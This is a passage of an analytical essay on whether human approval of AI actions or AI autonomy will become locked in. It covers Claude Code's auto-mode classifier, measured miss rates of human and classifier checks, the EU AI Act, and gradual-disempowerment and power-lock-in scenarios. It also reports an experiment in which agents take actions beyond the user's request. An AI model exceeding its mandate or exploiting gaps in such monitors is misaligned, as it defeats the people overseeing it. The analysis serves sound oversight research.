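Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) of the Wharton School also found that paying people to check AI properly becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work.

In a simplified version, checking a piece of work takes a reviewer effort worth 1 and always catches any error. The AI makes an error in a fraction e of cases. The firm sees only whether the final result is right. It pays the reviewer a bonus b if it is and cannot fine the reviewer if it isn't. A reviewer who checks gets b - 1, while one who approves everything gets (1 - e)b on average. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if b is at least 1/e.

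| AI error rate | Bonus needed per case | Loss per error at which the firm gains by paying for checks | Loss per error at which checks are worth the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

When the error rate is 1 percent and each error costs 5,000, a check is well worth the effort, yet the firm would rather let the AI act alone. This loss comes from hidden effort, so it would arise even without path dependence.

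The result depends on how the firm pays the reviewer. If it can see which errors the reviewer caught, it can pay 100 for each one, an average of only 1 per case. It can also plant errors for reviewers to find. Bastani and Cachon's recommendations include AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

Experiments support the premise that better AI makes people less attentive. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one stayed alert. Bonuses can help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that well-targeted ones improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks because they had to think harder.

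The paradox links the two arrangements, because if autonomous systems improve through use, each improvement makes attentive approval harder. But each improvement also reduces the harm from dropping approval, so moving to autonomy for this reason isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Hila's extension of Arthur

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff formula to people who choose how carefully to check AI output. If nA people take path A, which is to delegate with little checking, the utility of that path to each of them is

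U(nA) = P(nA)/C + r·nA.

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the gain from each additional person who works the same way. In Arthur's version, P is fixed. Hila lets P fall as adoption grows, at least beyond some level, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge results.

Suppose 100 people are choosing, quality is 20 - 0.1nA, and effort is 2. If r is 0.08, the utility of delegating rises from 10 to 13 when everyone delegates, although quality has halved. If r is 0.02, utility falls from 10 to 7. In that case, if checking carefully gives a utility of 8.5, people would stop switching to delegation after about 50 had, and the two practices would coexist. Under the formula, delegation therefore has increasing returns only if r exceeds the quality lost per adopter divided by the effort, which is 0.05 here. Hila doesn't estimate r, so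 whether delegation has increasing returns remains open.

Hila also distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game, which are easy to confuse. The payoffs below are invented to fit Hila's rankings.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 4 each | 4 each |
| I check, you don't | 1 for me | 1 for me |
| You check, I don't | 5 for me | 3 for me |
| Neither checks | 2 each | 2 each |

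The two games differ only in the third row. In the prisoner's dilemma, whatever you do, I do better by not checking, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 1. So we both end up not checking, even if we started out careful. In the coordination game, I do best by copying you, so either careful checking or careless delegation can last, and which one prevails depends on what people did earlier.

Hila applies the term "lock-in" broadly, but in the strict sense it fits only the coordination game, where history selects one of several stable outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, too, no one gains by changing course alone, but history plays no part in that. A single agreement to start checking is enough in the coordination game, because nobody then wants to break it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma somebody has to keep enforcing the agreement unless the same people deal with each other often enough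 to punish cheating.

Hila treats the choice between careful and careless use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, because much of the harm from errors falls on others. The coordination game describes norms within a group, such as whether colleagues disclose their use of AI and record where results came from. Audit habits are norms of this kind, so they are the best candidate for a lock-in that favours human approval.

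### The Claude Code default

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would run in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had set their own default kept it. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

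On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to notify administrators at large organisations on its Enterprise plan before making the same change for them.

Anthropic mainly argued that users had come to approve permission prompts by reflex. They approved 97 percent of them. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, so readers can work out how many commands both stopped and how many both let through.

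| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

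This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions were flagged. Suppose the system flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, which is possible if auto-mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode's advantage disappears once its sessions are flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

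The experiment with testers is better designed, but it compares the classifier with habitual clicking rather than careful approval. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. Its data show that users can be critical when they have something substantial to judge, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, against 3 percent of individual permission requests. In its earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

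Yan, who works independently of the vendors, got a very different figure for human approval. The 34 participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those that went beyond the user's request, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. In another version, a model let routine actions through and referred the rest, including all the excessive ones, to participants, who blocked 53.9 percent of the excessive actions. So cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter. The excessive actions were milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, the session was short, and the prompts were in plain language. How well people catch bad actions evidently depends a great deal on how and how often the system asks for approval.

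In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe. Willison also pointed out that the classifier had missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

### Lock-in or a better option?

Approval was losing users even though it was the default. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission checks. Approval was therefore not locked in, at least among programmers. For people who had already switched off the checks, auto mode was probably an improvement.

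The 97 percent approval rate is weaker evidence of what users want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference.

Autonomy isn't locked in either, so far. A user can press a key to go back to approving each action, and one user's choice of mode has little effect on how well the other mode works for somebody else. Arthur's mechanism depends on that influence between users, so it has little effect here. Autonomy does have a sponsor in Anthropic, which gains if its agents get more work done. Anthropic changed the setting for everyone who had not chosen one. A week earlier, it had stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's extra computation, which is a small subsidy.

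Other companies have moved in a similar direction. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ways of reducing approval prompts in rival coding tools, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Vendors may agree because autonomy is better, or because they all have customers who dislike interruptions. This shift could become lock-in if vendors stopped maintaining good approval screens because few people used them.

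A vendor could test how much the default matters by randomly assigning new users to one of the two modes and letting them switch. If both groups reached the same mix of modes within a few months, the default would have had no lasting effect and the process would be ergodic. If most people in each group kept the mode they started with, the default would be determining the outcome, whichever mode was better. Comparing Team and Enterprise customers is a poor substitute because they chose their plans and do different work.

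To judge which mode is better, researchers would need the rate of serious harm per task across all sessions, not only flagged ones. They would also need to compare auto mode with the best form of approval, in which a reviewer who has a reason to read the prompts gets only a few clear ones. They could also show the same planted commands to people who have used auto mode for a year and to people who have kept approving actions themselves. If the auto mode users caught fewer, returning to approval would be getting harder, even though changing the setting still took one keystroke.

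## How standards, defaults and laws could fix the human role in AI systems

A Claude Code user can press one key to go back to approving each action, but an airline or a government office often has less choice. Laws set how many people must take part in some decisions, and technical standards determine whether a program can ask a person for permission. Laws and standards usually change more slowly than AI models, so they could keep an arrangement in place long after the reasons for it have gone.

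### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it.

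Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't require a human in the loop in the strict sense, where a person approves an action before the system takes it. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a system that acts alone while a trained person watches may comply. Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other bodily features against a database from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 is therefore more likely to lock in human supervision than human approval.

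The high-risk duties have not yet started. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved their main start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AI in products already covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

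The delay increases the number of systems in use that are exempt from the rules. If the number of high-risk systems doubles every year and none retire, 16 extra months make the exempt group about 2.5 times as large. Owners also have a reason to avoid big modifications, and this could keep old forms of oversight in use. How long they stay in use depends partly on whether regulators treat putting a new AI model in an old product as a substantial modification.

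The lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. European standards bodies are supposed to spell out what the Act's general duties mean in practice, and providers can then show compliance by following their standards. A committee's definition of effective oversight may thus matter as much as the law's wording. The definition most providers used would also have increasing returns, because auditors, software suppliers and trainers would adapt to it.

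### Drivers and pilots

Laws that assume a human operator can later hinder automation. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, required every moving vehicle to have a driver, so countries that wanted automated cars had to amend it. An amendment in force since 2016 allowed automated systems that a driver could override or switch off. Another, in force since 2022, treats the driver requirement as met while an automated system that complies with the relevant rules is driving.

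American federal safety standards also assumed a driver and required controls such as a brake pedal. A manufacturer that wanted to leave these out needed an exemption, which covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Robotaxi companies avoided needing one by using ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals and leaving the driver's seat empty, so the standards preserved the equipment without preserving the human role.

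Airliner crews shrank from as many as five people to two as equipment replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. US airlines must still carry at least two pilots, however capable the autopilot is. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show that leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as having two.

The two-pilot rule is partly self-reinforcing, because manufacturers design cockpits for two people, airlines train pilots to check each other, and nobody builds up a record of large airliners flown by one pilot. But a second pilot also protects the flight if the first falls ill or makes a mistake, so the rule's survival isn't evidence of lock-in to an inferior practice.

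### Can the required humans oversee well?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because vendors and agencies can point to the human overseer and avoid blame. Green proposes instead that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve these justifications before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

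Policymakers often add a person to make up for something a machine does badly. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering list of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, when it has problems of its own, such as a sudden handover to somebody who has not been following events.

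Crootof and colleagues want regulators to decide what the person in an AI system is for. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time, information and the authority to overrule the system, while someone who is there to slow a decision down may need only a compulsory pause. Neither measure will help if the real purpose is to have somebody to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* distinguishes trivial monitoring from a single human action at the end of a process and from continuous interaction between person and machine. It finds that these arrangements differ greatly in safety and legal status, and that British and EU law concentrates on some that may not achieve what lawmakers want.

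Under the usual American test of negligence, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss, so the quality of oversight matters. If an AI system makes an error in 1 percent of cases and each error costs 10,000, the expected loss is 100 per case. If reviewing a case costs 50, a reviewer who catches every error is worth paying for, but one who catches a fifth of them saves only 20 per case, less than the review costs.

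Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies this test and objects that laws require the presence of oversight but not the capacity for it. Much of this criticism holds for Article 14, which sets no test of how many errors the overseer actually catches. But it is a little unfair, because Article 14 does require providers to make understanding and intervention possible.

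Htin proposes requiring organisations that use AI to design work around human abilities and train staff on the AI's failures. He would also presume developers negligent after an unexplained harm unless they had followed a recognised standard. Texas already protects developers who follow a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another nationally recognised one. Such protection gives firms a strong reason to adopt whatever standard courts already know. If that standard contains a weak form of oversight, that form will spread too.

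### Agent protocols and identity standards

An agent that books a flight or changes a database has to prove to other programs whom it works for and what it may do. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on their identity and permissions, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a demonstration project, not a standard. It covers agents inside organisations and leaves unknown outside agents for later work.

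Booth and colleagues want identity systems to manage agents across a range "from controlled human-in-the-loop approval to autonomous action", and they favour neither mode. They ask how to tie an agent's identity to a person's so that the person can authorise its actions, and how to keep records that trace each action back to that authorisation. The human role depends on how engineers answer these questions.

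One of the standards they are considering is OAuth, which lets a user give one program limited access to another. The user typically consents once, and the program receives a token that it can use until the token expires. If an agent gets a 30-day token for payments of up to 100 each and makes ten payments a day, one decision by the person allows the agent to make 300 of its own. OAuth also lets a program obtain a token in its own right, with no user present. Asking a person about each payment requires an extra exchange of messages, which extensions to the standard support.

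Booth and colleagues also list the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data. Its 2025 specification stated that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool's use. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that engineers can depart from for good reason, so MCP did not guarantee a human decision. The specification also let each application design its own way of involving the user.

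Support for human approval of an AI agent's actions has a network externality, because a request may have to pass through several programs to reach a person. If 80 percent of programs can pass requests on, a request that needs five of them gets through only 33 percent of the time, so a firm that adds the feature alone gains little. A standards committee could make the feature compulsory while few programs exist, but if it waits, every program already in use will have to change. A gateway that holds an agent's action until someone approves it could cover some of the programs that lack the feature.

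Rules written into software can also be hard to change. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, examined courts in which judges work with AI. Human judges retire, and new ones bring different experience, so the law gradually adapts. A program trained on past decisions repeats them until somebody retrains it, and people may not notice that it contains a rule. This objection is weaker for current models, which can follow a new written instruction without retraining. But officials still have to notice that a rule is out of date, agree on a new one and pay for the change.

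### Could people lose control for good?

Human control could disappear without anybody deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight will be outcompeted by firms that hand decisions to AI, and that states face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence, including laws that require oversight, to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more a firm gains by evading it, and countries that keep such rules may fall behind those that don't.

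This process is path dependent because people lose skills, income and political influence along the way. Competition alone would not make it so, because if autonomous firms win whatever the starting point, the outcome is ergodic and early choices affect only its date. Firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in human skills, which makes automation more attractive. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, just as governments with large oil revenues have depended less on theirs. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. Once people have lost their income and influence, they might be unable to reverse a bad arrangement that they could have reversed earlier.

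Attempts to protect people can make this worse. If the state distributes the profits from AI, households keep their income but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism and present little data that it has begun. They propose ways to check, for example by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much spending no person supervises.

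In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a more deliberate route to lock-in. A dominant government could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the system in several places and use the original to check later versions for drift. MacAskill is concerned with values and political power, but the same mechanism could preserve any rule, including one that requires human consent for important decisions or one that rules it out.

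MacAskill also argues that a short hold on power could become a permanent one. Rulers who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The argument depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. If rulers have a 10 percent chance of losing power in every period, they have only a 35 percent chance of keeping it for ten periods, and they will lose it eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, they have an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

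Past rulers did not manage this, but MacAskill replies that they died, could not fix the values of their successors and faced upheavals that advanced technology might prevent. His argument that history is a poor guide is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the risk would fall fast enough, and it depends on AI far more capable than any office agent.

### Approval in name only

An ineffective form of approval could also become permanent. Suppose a law fines firms that let an AI system act without human approval, but nobody checks whether the approver reads what they approve. The costs below are invented and cover one firm for one year. The firm pays for a quarter of the harm that errors cause, and other people bear the rest.

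| | No approval | Unread approval | Careful approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Fine | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm from errors | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Firm's share of the harm | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total cost to the firm | 12 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Total cost to everyone, without the fine | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The firm chooses unread approval, which costs society most. If it had to pay for all the harm, careful approval would cost it 6 and unread approval 9, so it would choose careful approval.

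Changing who pays would solve this problem while it is only a matter of incentives. It becomes harder to solve once other people build on the practice of approving AI output without reading it. Auditors write checklists that count signatures, software makers design their products around a single approval button, and officials can cite the approval rule as proof that they acted. A firm that then reviewed carefully would be slower than its rivals and get no credit for it.

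The person who signs has the clearest reason to object but usually has little power. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

Approval became a formality for many Claude Code users, but there is less evidence that such formalities last. Anthropic responded by changing the default. If a law had required approval of every action, Anthropic could only have improved the prompts or kept the formality. Ineffective approval is therefore most likely to persist where a law requires it and nobody measures what it catches.

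### Will anything harden at all?

Companies now replace AI models within months, so they often have reason to reconsider how much freedom to give the models. Changing an agent's permissions costs far less than moving railway track. Programmers were already abandoning approval prompts while these were the default, and EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they applied to anyone. If this continues, neither human approval nor autonomous operation will last long enough to become locked in.

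Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also doubts that humans will lose control smoothly. Jedlička objects that accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence but none that opposes it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, as American screenwriters did when they won rules on the use of AI in 2023. Institutions in the United States, the EU and China also differ so much that AI should spread at different speeds and along several paths, some of which may reverse. The expectation of extremely powerful AI could alone provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

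This is a strong objection to the idea that a single gradual path is likely, but a weaker reason to think that nothing will become fixed, which Jedlička doesn't claim. Jedlička includes path dependence and lock-in among the paper's mechanisms, and expects early decisions about training and governance to have lasting effects on later systems.

The historical cases also give limited support. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, was often short-lived. Jedlička also attributes the US adoption of the Stephenson gauge largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War, but the South kept its own gauge for two decades afterwards, until a railway cartel organised the change.

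Kulveit and colleagues also partly address what happens when some countries limit AI and others don't. If the countries that limit it grow more slowly, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least control. Whether this happens depends on how much oversight costs, which nobody has measured for a whole economy.

Firms can reconsider a practice frequently and still get locked in if change is easier in one direction. Suppose that with each new model, a firm has a 30 percent chance of judging it safe enough to run without human approval. If firms decide afresh each time, about 30 percent of them work without approval at any given point. If they make the same judgments but dismiss their reviewers when they drop approval, so that nobody restores it, about 88 percent will have dropped it after six models.

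### Designs that keep the choice open

Utah is trying a staged approach to physician oversight of AI. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample.

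The number of checks determines which errors the pilot is likely to find. If the system made a serious mistake with 1 percent of patients, there would be a 37 percent chance that the first 100 included no such mistake, but less than a 1 percent chance that 500 included none. If it made one with 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 61 percent chance that even 500 included none. The pilot is therefore likely to include common mistakes but may include no rare ones, and the physicians still have to recognise those that occur. This is more acceptable for acne creams than for drugs that can kill.

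In the published outline, oversight loosens as the number of patients grows. Utah would keep its options more open if a high error rate also returned the system to full physician approval, and if enough physicians remained available to provide it. Planted errors could show whether those physicians were still reading carefully.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so people who want to keep the law must assemble a majority, instead of people who want to end it. Legislators may still renew a law without much thought. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act that were due to expire.

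A sunset clause also favours whichever arrangement applies after the law expires. Autonomous operation becomes the norm when a law requiring approval lapses, while the end of a permit for autonomous operation brings approval back. Short terms can also discourage investment. A firm that needs five years to recover the cost of good review tools has little reason to buy them under a law that may end in three.

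For AI in courts, Crootof recommends giving the software an expiry date, with compulsory updates, planned obsolescence and a budget for both. Crootof also cites a proposal to replace AI judges every three years so that their decisions keep up with changing attitudes. These deadlines would force officials to review the system, but a new system trained on the old one's decisions could carry its rules forward.

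Technical standards can support both modes. A protocol could require every program to pass on requests for human approval but let the user decide when to ask for it. Suppose adding this feature to 10,000 programs would cost 100 each now or 1,000 each later. Adding it now is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 percent chance that people will need it. David's advice to keep options open is cheapest to follow at this stage. But an approval feature that nobody uses may stop working unnoticed, so a standard would also have to require regular tests.

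### Rules for autonomous weapons

The choice may be harder to reopen for weapons, because armed forces keep equipment for decades and cannot easily inspect each other's software. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

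The agreement does not yet settle the human role. A text that mentions human control could still allow a great deal of autonomy. US Defense Department policy, for example, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't oblige a person to approve each strike. Armed forces can keep buying autonomous weapons in the meantime, and states that own many of them will have a reason to prefer definitions their weapons already meet.

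How strong the rules need to be depends on whether governments face a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, even a nonbinding agreement might be enough to reassure them. A prisoner's dilemma could arise because waiting for a person's approval makes a weapon slower, and then somebody would have to enforce the agreement. That would be difficult because, although inspectors can count missiles, whether a drone waits for approval may depend on a software setting that its owner can change after they leave. The agreement could require armed forces to record who authorised each strike, as Booth and colleagues propose for tracing office agents' actions back to a person. Investigators could then check the records after an attack, unless the state withheld or forged them.
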